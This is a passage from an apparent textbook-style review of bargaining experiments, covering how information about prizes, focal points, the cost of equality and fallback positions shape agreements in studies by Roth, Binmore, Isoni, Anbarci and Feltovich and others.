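A harder problem is that people may care about what the other player gets. Someone with a $20 prize may feel less happy about taking 50 tickets after learning that the other player can win only $5. The utility of 50 tickets would then depend on the other player's prize. Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, reply that a bargaining theory has to use quantities that can be measured independently of the bargaining. If we could revise people's utilities afterwards to fit whatever they agreed on, no experiment could refute a theory. This is a good reason not to adjust utilities after the fact, but it doesn't show that people are indifferent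 to each other's winnings. An experimenter could separately measure how much they care, for example with a dictator game.

### Knowing the other player's prize

In the 1979 experiment, students sat at separate computer terminals and could send each other any message that didn't reveal who they were. Each played four games in random order against different opponents. Some pairs knew both players' prizes, while in other pairs each player knew only their own. The small prize was always zero.

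The table shows how many more tickets player 1 received than player 2, on average. An equal split of the tickets gives a difference of 0. In the games with unequal prizes, player 1 had the smaller prize, and the players would expect to win equal amounts of money if player 1 got 75 tickets and player 2 got 25, a difference of 50.

| Large prizes of players 1 and 2 | Limit on player 2's tickets | Both prizes known (11 pairs) | Only own prize known (8 pairs) |
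|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $1 | none | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $1 and $1 | 60 | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | none | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 60 | 21.6 | 2.5 |

Players who knew only their own prize split the tickets almost equally in every game. When both knew the prizes were unequal and there was no limit, the player with the smaller prize got about 67 tickets on average and the other got about 33. Those shares are worth 84 cents and $1.23 in expected winnings, compared with 63 cents and $1.88 under an equal split of the tickets. Agreements also varied much more among these pairs, with a standard deviation of 19 points instead of 5.

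The possible utilities were the same whether or not the players knew both prizes, so no solution that depends only on utilities can explain the gap. In both games with the limit of 60 tickets, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also predicts 62.5 tickets for player 1 and 37.5 for player 2, a difference of 25, but the difference for pairs who knew only their own prizes stayed within 3 points of zero.

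Changing the prizes made almost no difference to how the pairs with less information behaved. This is consistent with scale invariance, but they may simply have divided equally the only thing they could both see.

### Chips with hidden values

Roth and Malouf designed their 1982 experiment to separate these two explanations. Forty-six pairs of students played four games each, dividing chips that they could exchange for cash. Player 1's chips were worth 1 cent each, while player 2's were worth 1 cent in some pairs and 3 cents in others. Either both players knew both values, or each knew only their own and a monitor intercepted any message that revealed a value.

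| Average number of chips by which player 1's share exceeded player 2's | Chips worth the same to both | Player 2's chips worth three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Both values known | 1.3 | 42.3 |
| Only own value known | 3.1 | 1.9 |

The average of 42.3 excludes one strange agreement that gave player 2 all 100 chips. Including it lowers the average to about 39.

Two of the four games also contained a change of scale that both players could see. Player 1 had to give up two chips for each one player 2 gained, so player 1 could get at most 150 chips and player 2 at most 75. Scale invariance, together with efficiency and symmetry, requires each player to get half of their maximum, which is 75 chips for player 1 and 37.5 for player 2. Players who didn't know each other's chip values mostly agreed on 50 each, and their totals in these games differed by 2 to 7 chips on average. Roth and Malouf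 rejected the predicted difference of 37.5 at the 0.1 per cent level. Equal splitting therefore explains the 1979 result much better than scale invariance does. Players with little information seemed to ignore the prizes because they couldn't compare them.

The chip games also help to answer the objection that money is not utility. In the simplest game with unequal values, the 1982 players divided chips worth 1 and 3 cents, and the 1979 players divided lottery tickets for prizes of $1.25 and $3.75. The ratio was the same, so equal money required a 75–25 split in both games. The average difference was 35 chips in 1982 (without the strange agreement) and 35 tickets in 1979. If attitudes to risk had been distorting the cash experiments, replacing the cash with lottery tickets should have changed the result, but at stakes of a dollar or two it apparently didn't.

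Roth and Malouf suggest that social pressure made the results of Nydegger and Owen's face-to-face experiment completely uniform, since it may well have mattered more to the players than a few cents. Social pressure can't be the only reason players moved towards equal money, because anonymous players did too, but it may explain why nobody deviated in the face-to-face experiment.

### Equality when it wastes tickets

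In some bargaining problems, no efficient agreement gives both parties the same payoff. Roth and Malouf used two such problems to test whether people would waste part of the gains to keep payoffs equal. Both players had a large prize of $10 and a small prize of $5, but each knew only their own prizes.

In one game, player 1 could have at most 60 tickets and player 2 at most 30, and neither limit depended on what the other player took. Strict equality requires 30–30, which throws away 30 of player 1's tickets and doesn't help player 2. Of 19 pairs, 17 agreed on 60–30 and only one on 30–30.

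The other game had 90 tickets, of which player 2 could have at most 40. Ten of the 19 pairs chose 50–40, the efficient agreement closest to equality. Two pairs chose equal splits that wasted some tickets, one at 40–40 and the other at 39–39. Three pairs gave player 1 more than 50, and four failed to agree. Every pair agreed in the 60–30 game, probably because both players could have their maximum at the same time.

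These players were willing to let somebody else get more, but the player with fewer tickets never had to give any up, so this is a weak test of how much they valued equality. In Paris and Tokyo, by contrast, some people accepted less than their fallback to reach an equal split.

### Is it the information or the arguments?

Knowing both prizes also changes what the players can say to each other. The player with the smaller prize can point to the difference to argue for more tickets. Messages are part of a player's strategy, so a game theorist could say that the 1979 players with full information were playing a different game from those without it.

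Roth, Malouf and Murnighan (1981), in *Sociological versus strategic factors in bargaining*, tested this by stating the prizes in chips, each with a cash value. The players again bargained over lottery tickets and always knew their own prize in both chips and money. Roth and Schoumaker (1982), in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, describe what the players knew about each other's prizes and how they divided the tickets:

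| Condition | Known about the other's prize | Typical agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Low information | nothing | close to 50–50 |
| Intermediate information | number of chips, but not their value | close to 50–50 |
| High information | number of chips and their value | shifted towards equal expected money |

The intermediate condition let players argue just as they could with full information about money. A player could say "your prize is four times mine" about chips as easily as about dollars. If arguments of this kind caused the shift in 1979, players with fewer chips should have received more tickets. The experimenters expected this result but didn't find it.

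Roth and colleagues concluded that sociological factors, unrelated to the usual economic description of a game, can decide the outcome. According to Crawford, they thought money had a meaning outside the laboratory that chips lacked. A simpler explanation is that the number of chips was a poor guide to who stood to win more money, because in half of the games the player with more chips had the less valuable prize. Someone who cared only about real winnings had good reason to ignore it. The experiment therefore shows that the opportunity to argue isn't a sufficient explanation, but it doesn't rule out concern about the other player's money.

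### Who knows, and who knows that they know

In the experiments described so far, either both players knew the other's prize or neither did. *The Role of Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Murnighan, 1982) varied each player's knowledge of the other's prize separately. One player had a $20 prize and the other a $5 prize, so equal expected winnings required 20 tickets for the $20 player and 80 for the $5 player. Players always knew their own prize and could tell the other player what it was.

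The experimenters also varied whether this information was common knowledge. Something is common knowledge if both players know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on. In half the conditions, both players learned from shared instructions who would be told what. In the other half, players learned only that their opponent might or might not know their prize.

The agreements depended mostly on whether the $5 player knew both prizes. According to Crawford, they clustered around 50–50 when the $5 player did not, and shifted more than halfway towards equal expected money when the $5 player did. It made little difference whether the $20 player knew.

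This is hard to explain by generosity. A $20 player who knew both prizes could see that an equal split of the tickets was worth $10 to them and $2.50 to the other player, and could have offered more. Crawford reports that when both players knew that only the $20 player had this information, the $20 players usually refused to reveal their prize. Many $5 players wrote that they suspected unfair treatment, but most of them settled for 50–50.

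The results could reflect a dislike of getting less than the other player. A $5 player who can see the gap may refuse an agreement that the same player would have accepted without seeing it. The results could also come from selfish players who appeal to whichever standard of fairness favours them. We can't tell from the agreements alone which of these motives was at work.

The share of games that ended without an agreement also depended on what the players knew, as the slides report:

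| Who knows both prizes | Common knowledge | Not common knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

Roth and Schoumaker summarise this as more disagreement when information was not common knowledge. The increase comes entirely from the two conditions in which the $5 player knew both prizes. In the other two, disagreement was slightly rarer without common knowledge. One plausible reason for the increase is that when an informed $5 player demands extra tickets, a $20 player who isn't sure what the opponent knows may think the demand is a bluff. With common knowledge, both players know whether such a demand could be based on fact.

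Inexperience or irrationality probably doesn't explain the effect of information. Roth and Schoumaker report that outcomes in the conditions without common knowledge were very close to an equilibrium, in which no player could expect to do better by changing only their own strategy.

Ultimatum games show a similar pattern. *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed* reviews experiments that hid the size of the sum from one or both players. These generally found lower offers and higher acceptance rates. People who don't know how much there is to divide can't easily tell that an offer is unfair, so they may accept one they would otherwise reject.

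### Which quantity do people equalise?

When both players can see how much money each would get, they equalise money more often than anything else. Crawford summarises the lottery experiments with a ranking of norms in which equal money comes first, then equal tickets, then equal chips. Players follow the highest-ranked norm they can work out from their shared information. The ranking fits these experiments well, as expected, because Crawford drew it up to describe them. The results from Paris and Tokyo also support putting money ahead of objects. Many pairs there gave more hens to the farmer whose hens laid fewer eggs, so that both would earn the same.

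The averages make equal money look less popular than it was. Roth and Malouf describe the typical agreement under full information as about halfway between equal chips (or tickets) and equal money, which may suggest that pairs compromised. But their list of individual agreements shows that when both players knew their chips had unequal values, 23 of the 46 agreements gave them exactly equal money, and only 2 gave them exactly equal numbers of chips. Most of the rest fell in between and pulled the average away from equal money. In Roth and Murnighan's experiment, agreements clustered at equal tickets and at equal expected money, so an average halfway between them would describe few of the actual pairs.

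Navarro and Veszteg (2025), in *On welfarism and scale invariance*, tested whether people bargain over utilities or over things they can observe, such as money. They varied both the bargaining problem and what the parties knew about each other. Welfarism is the assumption that the agreement depends only on the parties' utilities, not on the objects or money that produce them. They found support for welfarism and scale invariance when the relevant information was private. Overall, agreements hardly changed when only the anchoring points of a utility scale moved, but they did change when its units changed.

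That difference makes sense if people compare gains in money. Paying one party a fixed sum whether or not it agrees moves the zero of its scale but doesn't change its gain from the deal. Doubling the value of its tokens does change that gain, and the other party will notice if it can see the new value. The support for scale invariance under private information may have the same explanation as the equal ticket splits in 1979. People who can't see each other's payoffs can't equalise them, so changing one party's payoffs doesn't change the agreement, even if nobody accepts scale invariance as a principle.

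## Do people settle on what is fair or on what stands out?

When both players in the lottery games knew both prizes, their agreements clustered at two outcomes, equal tickets and equal expected money. Both are forms of equality, so a sense of fairness could explain them. But bargainers also have to agree on one outcome, and an equal split is one that both will think of. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling proposed that people often settle on an outcome because each expects the other to expect it. He called such an outcome a focal point.

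In Schelling's best-known bargaining example, two army commanders want to avoid a battle but can't talk to each other. Each could halt anywhere, but if a river lies between them, each can guess that the other will halt there. The river may leave one army with the worse land, and its commander may still accept it because no other line would occur to both of them. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, distinguish focal points that stand out because of the payoffs, such as an equal split, from those that stand out because of labels or other details that don't affect payoffs.

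Schelling thought that focal points would also matter when people can talk. Suppose bargaining ends at midnight. Just before midnight, neither side has time to reply, so both have to make a final offer without knowing the other's. If both know that they would then settle on the river, neither has a reason to accept anything worse earlier.

Alvin Roth, who ran the lottery experiments, used this idea to explain why agreements clustered around equal tickets and equal money, since both stand out. It explains the results about as well as fairness does, so experimenters have tried to separate the two explanations by changing what stands out or by making equality cost the bargainers money.

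### Teaching groups a convention

Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993), in *Focal Points and Bargaining*, tried to teach different bargaining solutions to 21 groups of twelve students at the University of Michigan. In each game, two players claimed lottery tickets for a $10 prize at the same time. If the claims were compatible, both players got what they had claimed. Claims slightly over the limit succeeded with some probability, and if the claims were well over it, both players got nothing. Player 1 could get at most 10 tickets and player 2 at most 5, and everyone played each role about half the time.

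The first ten games were practice against computer programs, and the students knew this. The programs' claims moved gradually towards one of four solutions. The students then played 40 games against one another, with a new partner each time. A display showed the latest claims of everyone else in the group, and in 16 groups it also showed how many tickets any claim would earn on average against those claims.

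The table covers three of the solutions and gives the average of the median claims for the groups that practised each one. Player 1's tickets come first.

| Solution in practice | Tickets under that solution | First games against people | Last games | Called fair afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains (5 groups) | 4.1, 4.1 | 4.8, 3.8 | 6.7, 3.5 | 6.2, 3.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky (3 groups) | 6.8, 3.4 | 6.5, 3.3 | 7.6, 3.2 | 7.5, 3.2 |
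| Nash (3 groups) | 8.4, 2.9 | 8.0, 3.0 | 8.3, 3.0 | 8.1, 3.0 |

Five more groups practised the utilitarian solution of 9.9 and 2.1 tickets. They were close to it at the end of practice, but moved about one ticket away in their first games against people and finished 1.5 tickets away, towards the Nash solution. The remaining five groups practised equal gains without the display of average earnings and abandoned it too.

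So practice could start a group almost anywhere, but the groups ended close to the game's twelve equilibria. These run from (6.3, 3.6) to (9.3, 2.5), a range that includes the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions but not the other two.

The payoffs may explain why equal gains didn't last. Moving from equal gains to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution raises player 1's tickets by 66 per cent and lowers player 2's by only 17 per cent, so player 1 has a lot to gain from claiming more and player 2 loses little by giving way. At the utilitarian solution, player 2 has the stronger reason to claim more, because moving to the Nash solution raises player 2's tickets by 38 per cent and lowers player 1's by about 15 per cent.

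Binmore and colleagues admit that their display may have encouraged students to maximise their earnings by drawing attention to those earnings. This is less likely because groups that weren't shown average earnings reached much the same outcome, although they could still see everyone's latest claims.

### Do opinions about fairness follow experience?

After the last game, the students said what amount they thought was fair for each player. The median answer in each group followed the group's final claims almost one for one, and those claims accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in medians between groups. Binmore and colleagues suggest that people come to see whatever has become established as fair, and that what becomes established depends on strategy.

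The experimenters chose the practice programs, and groups that had practised different solutions later gave different answers. The results are therefore hard to explain by saying that each group simply played what it already thought was fair. Experience probably influenced what people said, but there are three reasons to doubt that it changed their moral opinions.

First, everyone played both roles. A student who got 8 tickets as player 1 and 3 as player 2 could expect to do as well as anybody else over the session, so students could call that division fair without accepting that one person should permanently get more than another. The division was also better for everyone than equal gains, since the two roles together earned about 11 tickets instead of 8.

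Second, the medians don't show how much the students disagreed about what was fair, even after they had learned what to claim. For individual students, the final claim accounted for only 14 per cent of the variation in what they called fair. In the eleven groups in the table, opinions about player 1's fair share typically varied about four times as much as the final claims.

Third, they may have taken "fair" to mean "normal here". They had just played 40 games, and only 35 per cent said that people ought to "play fair" in this situation. The rest thought it was acceptable to use whatever bargaining power they had. Asking the same question before the games would have shown whether anyone had changed their mind.

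Isoni, Sugden and Zheng cite this experiment as evidence that precedents can have lasting effects, along with Roth and Schoumaker's 1983 study, in which players formed different habits by playing against computer opponents. In Michigan, however, a precedent lasted only if nobody had much to gain by departing from it.

### How much will people pay for equality?

If people choose equality only because it is easy to agree on, they should quickly look for something else when equality costs them more money, at least if they can talk. In 1988, Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker made the two prizes in a lottery game more unequal and found that fewer pairs settled on equal expected money. But this both lowered the payoff from equality and raised the total payoff from inequality, so it isn't clear which mattered.

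Galeotti and colleagues changed one contract at a time in their Norwich lists. Pairs had two minutes to agree by chat and got nothing if they failed. The table shows lists in which the unequal contracts paid 40 points to one player and 120 to the other. Twenty points were worth £1, and the experimenters paid everyone for three of their 22 rounds.

| Equal contract pays each | Total earnings lost by choosing it | Chose equality, two unequal alternatives | Chose equality, one unequal alternative |
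|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | none | 95% | 93% |
| 70 | 13% | 83% | 91% |
| 60 | 25% | 79% | 64% |
| 50 | 38% | 46% | 32% |
| 40 | 50% | 4% | 5% |
| 30 | 63% | 7% | 0% |

Support for equality fell gradually as the equal contract's payoff dropped to 50, then almost disappeared at 40. At 40, the player who does worse under an unequal contract gets the same amount as under the equal one, so insisting on equality only reduces the other player's payoff.

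Raising the larger payoff also reduced support for equality. With an equal contract of 50 each and two unequal alternatives, 71 per cent of pairs chose equality when the larger payoff was 70, 46 per cent when it was 120 and 36 per cent when it was 240. People who mainly disliked inequality should have chosen the equal contract more often as the alternatives became more unequal.

If people care only about their own money, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions make precise predictions. Nash picks an equal contract of 70 over the unequal ones, because 70 × 70 = 4,900 is more than 40 × 120 = 4,800. It does not pick an equal contract of 60, whose product is 3,600. Kalai–Smorodinsky compares each player's payoff with the most that player could get, which is 120 for both. The unequal contracts give one player a third of that, so the rule picks the equal contract whenever it pays each player more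 than 40.

In the six lists with two unequal alternatives and an efficient equal contract, 68 per cent of pairs chose the contract that Kalai–Smorodinsky predicts and 51 per cent chose the one that Nash predicts. But Kalai–Smorodinsky predicts equality in all six, so the 68 per cent is just the share of pairs who chose equality. In Paris and Tokyo, Kalai–Smorodinsky did much worse than Nash. Neither rule predicts the gradual decline, but Galeotti and colleagues show that both rules can predict it if some people are selfish, some dislike inequality and some care about total earnings.

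Even allowing for different preferences, the Nash solution can't explain the compromise effect described earlier, in which fewer people choose an equal contract when one of the two unequal alternatives is removed. But the effect is small. Averaged over eleven pairs of lists, 40 per cent chose equality when there were two unequal alternatives and 35 per cent when there was one, a difference that was only just statistically significant. In the table, the difference is reversed when the equal contract pays 70.

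The chats show that some pairs used a fair procedure to choose an unequal contract. When a list had two unequal contracts, many pairs played rock-paper-scissors by typing their moves at an agreed second, and the winner got the contract they preferred. Losers nearly always accepted the result, though nothing forced them to. The game gave both players the same chance of the larger payoff, and it produced about half of the unequal agreements in these lists. Pairs almost never played it when there was only one unequal contract, even if they were stuck between that contract and the equal one.

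Fairness or equality came up in 25 per cent of the conversations that ended in an equal contract and 11 per cent of those that ended in an unequal one. Most pairs who split equally mentioned neither, perhaps because an equal split seemed too obvious to discuss. We would expect that if the pairs shared a moral view, but also if the equal split was a focal point.

### A compromise that Nash's axioms exclude

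In *What Price Compromise?*, Bone, Hey and Suckling (2006) studied a case where equality wastes part of the gains and the players can't easily make up for the loss. Two people, J and K, must agree on one of three bags, from which someone then draws a ball. J wins a prize if the ball is yellow, K wins if it is blue, and nobody wins if it is red. If they don't agree, neither wins.

| Bag | Yellow | Blue | Red | J's chance | K's chance | Product |
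|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0 | 75% | 25% | 0.1875 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 0 | 25% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 | 40% | 40% | 0.16 |

The Nash solution excludes bag C, which looks like a reasonable compromise, because it has the smallest product of the two players' chances. The solution still excludes bag C if one player has more bargaining power. The general Nash formula then multiplies J's chance to the power r by K's chance to the power 1 − r, for some r between 0 and 1. Bag C scores 0.4 for every r. Bags A and B both score 0.433 when r is one half, and for any other r one of them scores higher than that.

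An example shows why the axioms lead to this result. Suppose J and K must also choose between two prizes, Q and R. J thinks R is worth 58 per cent as much as Q, and K thinks Q is worth 58 per cent as much as R. Bag C with prize Q is worth 0.40 to J and 0.23 to K. Bag A with prize R is worth about 0.43 to J and 0.25 to K, so both prefer it. Both also prefer bag B with prize Q to bag C with prize R. Efficiency therefore rules out bag C with either prize, so they must choose A or B with one of the prizes. If we remove the prize they didn't choose, their choice stays the same by independence of irrelevant alternatives, so it still isn't C. Scale invariance extends this to any other prize, because changing the prize only changes the units of utility.

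In the experiment at the University of York, students took turns making offers by computer. They didn't know the size of either prize, so it was hard to arrange to share the winnings. After each refusal there was an 85 per cent chance that bargaining would continue. The bags held twice as many balls as in the table, so bag C had four yellow, four blue and two red. Out of 64 pairs, 46 (72 per cent) chose it. In another condition, bag C had only one red ball, which gave each player a 44 per cent chance, just high enough for the axioms to allow that choice, and 66 per cent chose it. The compromise was no less popular when it reduced the players' chances by more than the axioms permit.

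One student who turned down bag A wrote that the red balls were "a fair price to pay for equality". When refusing an offer left only a 15 per cent chance that bargaining would continue, the first proposer had much more power. In that condition, with two red balls in bag C, only 34 per cent of pairs chose it, and 36 per cent chose bag A, which favoured the first proposer.

Caring about the other player can't reconcile these results with Nash, because somebody who is just as happy when the other player wins will prefer A or B, where one of the two always wins. Players may have chosen C because they wanted equal chances, or because it is the only bag that doesn't require deciding whom to favour. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but it does suggest that the Norwich results weren't peculiar to cash. In Norwich, 79 per cent of pairs chose 60 each over two contracts that paid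 80 on average, a slightly larger sacrifice than the one in York.

### Labels and positions on a screen

Experimenters can separate the effect of focal points from that of fairness by changing details that don't affect payoffs. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues did this in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (2013). Two players who couldn't communicate saw a grid with a home square for each player and some discs worth money. Each player claimed discs, and if both claimed the same one, neither got anything. In some games each disc was nearer to one player's square, while in others the discs were equally far from both. The next table gives the results for games with two discs, as Isoni and colleagues report them in their review.

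| Value of the two discs | Left and right players who claimed the nearer disc | Share of the money earned, with position as a cue | Share earned without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| £6 and £5 | 76% and 78% | 65% | 49% |
| £8 and £3 | 66% and 62% | 51% | 46% |
| £10 and £1 | 66% and 52% | 37% | 35% |

The position cue helped most when the discs were worth nearly the same. When they were worth £10 and £1, it made no significant difference. When the players had no conflict of interest, the cue raised the share from 47 to 84 per cent, so they clearly understood it, but they became less willing to follow it as the difference in payoffs grew.

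Other labels can have even less influence. The review describes an experiment by Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich in which two players tried to choose the same option, and one option had the label X. When both would get $5 either way, 76 per cent chose X. When one player would get $5.10 and the other $5, only 52 per cent did, and the chance that two players would choose the same option fell from 64 to 38 per cent.

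An arbitrary cue can also compete with an equal split. In 1992, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden dealt cards at random to pairs of players. Each pair received four aces between them, which were worth £10 if pooled. Each player then demanded a share without knowing the other's demand. When both had two aces, 95 per cent of players demanded £5, but only about half did when one had three aces and the other had one. A third of the players with one ace demanded £2.50, their share if each ace counts equally, but only 12 per cent of those with three aces demanded £7.50. The players had not earned their aces, though some may still have thought that having more of them justified a larger share.

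Schelling's argument about the deadline implies that such cues should still work when people can negotiate. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling*, tested this with the same kind of grid, but let players see and change their claims for 90 seconds. With discs worth £6 and £5, 97 per cent of pairs took one disc each. In 58 per cent of pairs both players took the nearer disc, and in 39 per cent both took the farther one. The player nearer the £6 disc therefore earned about 19 pence more on average. With discs worth £8 and £3, both players took the nearer disc in 39 per cent of pairs and the farther one in 35 per cent, so position hardly mattered.

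Position had little influence when it favoured an unequal split. In one game the discs were worth £10, and following their positions would have given one player £4 and the other £6. Only 13 per cent of pairs did this, while 79 per cent took £5 each. When following the positions would have given a split of £3 and £7, no pair did so and 82 per cent split the money equally. If equality were just another cue, we might expect more pairs to have followed the positions. But players also disliked wasting money to achieve equality. In a game worth £11, following the layout would have given each player £5 and left the last £1 disc in the middle. None of the 72 pairs did this, and 94 per cent divided the money £6 to £5.

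## How much does a stronger fallback position earn?

In most of the experiments on focal points, both players got nothing if they failed to agree. Negotiators outside the laboratory often have unequal fallbacks. A worker with a second job offer loses little if pay talks collapse, so they can push for a higher wage. When experimenters give people unequal fallbacks, the person with the better one usually gets more, but a good deal less than the Nash solution predicts. The shortfall is smallest when one person's fallback is worth more than half the money, because an equal split would then leave that person worse off than no deal.

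### The predicted response

Suppose A and B divide £10, and receive a and b if they fail to agree. If A's share is x, the Nash solution maximises

(x − a)(10 − x − b).

The two gains always add up to 10 − a − b, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. So x − a = 10 − x − b, which gives

x = 5 + (a − b)/2.

Raising A's fallback by £1 therefore raises A's share by 50p, and raising B's fallback by £1 lowers A's share by 50p. A doesn't get the full pound because a better fallback also leaves £1 less to gain from agreeing, and A and B split that loss equally. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal-gains solutions give the same split here, since every pound A gives up goes to B.

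If £1 moves from B's fallback to A's, A's share should rise by the full pound. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, measure the combined effect of the two fallback changes on A's share and compare it with the predicted value of 1. This is a convenient benchmark because the prediction holds under several changes to the theory. For example, if A has more bargaining power and takes 70 per cent of the gains from agreement, moving a pound between the fallbacks still moves A's share by a pound.

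Risk aversion doesn't lower the prediction either. The Nash solution still predicts exactly 1 if people's attitudes to a gamble don't depend on their wealth, and at least 1 if they judge gains and losses in proportion to their wealth.

### Failed talks and the option to leave

In the Nash formula, a fallback is what both parties receive if talks fail, whereas nobody receives an outside option unless somebody decides to leave. Models in which the parties take turns making offers show why this difference matters.

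Suppose A and B take turns proposing how to split £10, and each refusal shrinks the money by a tenth. Let v be the fraction of the remaining money that a proposer can keep. Waiting to propose next is worth 0.9v to the other person, so the proposer offers exactly that. This gives v = 1 − 0.9v, so v is about 0.53. If A proposes first, A gets £5.26 and B gets £4.74. Now suppose B could leave and take £3 elsewhere. B would do better by staying, so the agreement doesn't change. If B could get £6 elsewhere, A would have to offer £6 to keep B from leaving. These outcomes match deal-me-out, apart from the small advantage of proposing first.

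Now suppose refusals don't shrink the money, but after each one there is a small chance p that the talks collapse and both parties get their fallbacks. Let A's share be x when A proposes and x′ when B proposes. Each proposer offers just enough to make the other indifferent between accepting and refusing:

x′ = (1 − p)x + pa

10 − x = (1 − p)(10 − x′) + pb

The first equation gives x − x′ = p(x − a), and the second gives x − x′ = p(10 − x′ − b), so the two gains, x − a and 10 − x′ − b, must be equal. As p gets smaller, x′ approaches x, and the agreement approaches the Nash solution. A fallback of £3 now helps B even though B would never choose it, because a refusal might lead to it.

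In a 1989 experiment, Binmore and colleagues compared deal-me-out with splitting the difference, which is how the Nash formula treats outside options. If A and B are dividing £10, and B's outside option is worth £3 while A's is worth nothing, splitting the difference gives B £6.50 and deal-me-out gives B £5. Deal-me-out performed well.

This supports the strategic model, but when both options are low, deal-me-out is the same as an equal split. People who always divide money in half would therefore make the same choices as people who understood that a threat to leave for £3 is empty. Games in which failed bargaining imposes the fallbacks on both players help separate these explanations, because even a low fallback should then affect the split.

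### How far shares move

Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, compared two bargaining games. In a Nash demand game, both players demand a share at the same time and get their fallbacks if the demands exceed the total. In unstructured bargaining, they exchange proposals freely until time runs out. The players knew the total and both fallbacks, which changed randomly from round to round. Fallbacks ranged from 5 to 45 per cent of the total, so an equal split always paid both players more than failing to agree.

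In the demand game, a £1 increase in a player's own fallback raised their demand by about 20p, and a £1 increase in the opponent's fallback lowered it by slightly less. Together, these effects were about 40 per cent of the predicted size. In unstructured bargaining, each effect was about 30p, or 60 per cent of the predicted 50p. The effects were smaller than predicted in both early and late rounds, and moderate changes in the stakes made little difference.

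Other bargaining games have produced similar results. Kahn and Murnighan (1993) varied five features of an alternating-offer game, including the second mover's outside option and the chance of a breakdown. According to Anbarci and Feltovich, payoffs and opening demands in that experiment changed by 48 to 88 per cent of the predicted amount.

The later experiment by Anbarci and Feltovich included fallbacks worth more than half the money. At the University of Aberdeen, 176 participants bargained anonymously over £10 in each of five rounds, with a new random partner each time. Before bargaining, they earned their fallbacks at a coding task, which added 15p for each correctly coded word. One player in each pair usually had shorter words to code and so earned a better fallback. In 105 of the 440 pairs, this player's fallback was worth more than £5. Players in unstructured bargaining had about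 two minutes and could send proposals but no messages.

The table shows the combined response that each rule predicts and the estimates from agreements, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Both fallbacks below half | One fallback above half |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky, equal gains | 1 | 1 |
| Equal division | 0 | 0 |
| Deal-me-out | 0 | 1 |
| Observed in the demand game | 0.25 (0.05 to 0.46) | 0.72 (0.55 to 0.89) |
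| Observed in unstructured bargaining | 0.68 (0.47 to 0.88) | 0.87 (0.72 to 1.02) |

The average fallbacks in the demand game were £4.33 for the stronger player and £2.53 for the weaker. Under the Nash solution, the stronger player should receive £1.80 more than the weaker, the same as the difference in their fallbacks. In the agreements they reached, the average payoffs were £5.07 and £4.40, a difference of only 67p. Players also left an average of 53p unclaimed because together they had demanded too little. In unstructured bargaining, the fallbacks differed by £1.71 and the agreed payoffs by £1.21.

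Anbarci and Feltovich describe the bottom right-hand result as approximately full use of bargaining power and say they know of no other such finding. But the interval includes 0.75 as well as 1, and the estimate falls to 0.82 when they include the pairs that failed to agree.

Even a response of exactly 1 wouldn't show that people follow the Nash solution, because deal-me-out predicts the same response once a fallback exceeds half the total. The stronger player then gets exactly that fallback. If two players split £10 and have fallbacks of £6 and £2, the stronger player gets £7 under Nash and £6 under deal-me-out. Moving £1 from the weaker player's fallback to the stronger player's raises the stronger player's share by £1 under both solutions.

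The Nash and deal-me-out predictions differ most when both fallbacks are below half, and neither matches the results there. Outcomes in the demand game are closer to deal-me-out, while those in unstructured bargaining are closer to Nash.

### Why people respond too little

The most obvious reason is that many pairs split the money in half. When both fallbacks were below £5, equal splits made up 54 per cent of agreements in the demand game and 42 per cent in unstructured bargaining. When one fallback was above £5, the figures fell to 5 and 8 per cent.

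By a rough calculation, equal splits could explain the whole shortfall in unstructured bargaining but only part of it in the demand game. The calculation assumes that pairs who split equally ignored their fallbacks, that everyone else responded fully, and that equal splits were equally common at all fallbacks below half. The average response would then be 0.58 in unstructured bargaining, a little below the observed 0.68, and 0.46 in the demand game, above the observed 0.25. So in the demand game, some players who didn't split equally must also have made too little of their fallbacks.

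Uncertainty about the other player's demand is probably the deciding factor. Suppose the fallbacks are £4 for A and £2 for B, so the Nash division gives A £6 and B £4, and each player considers demanding either their Nash share or £5.

| | B demands £4 | B demands £5 |
|---|---|---|
| A demands £6 | £6 and £4 | £4 and £2 |
| A demands £5 | £5 and £4 | £5 and £5 |

A does better by demanding £5 if the probability that B will demand £5 is more than 1/2, and B does better by demanding £5 if the probability that A will is more than 2/3. So even a selfish player should make an equal demand if people expect equal demands. In unstructured bargaining, asking for more is less risky because players can see each other's proposals before accepting anything.

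This also explains why a fallback above half makes such a large difference. If A's fallback is £6, demanding £5 can only hurt A, because A would get £6 if the demands clashed. B should therefore expect A to demand at least £6, and can no longer safely assume an equal split.

The uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, because people also under-respond to changes in their fallback when they don't have to guess what the other player will do. Anbarci and Feltovich describe an ultimatum game by Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues in which responders named the smallest offer they would accept. A selfish responder should accept anything above their fallback, whatever they expect the proposer to do. When the fallbacks changed, the amounts responders named moved by only 55 per cent as much as theory predicts.

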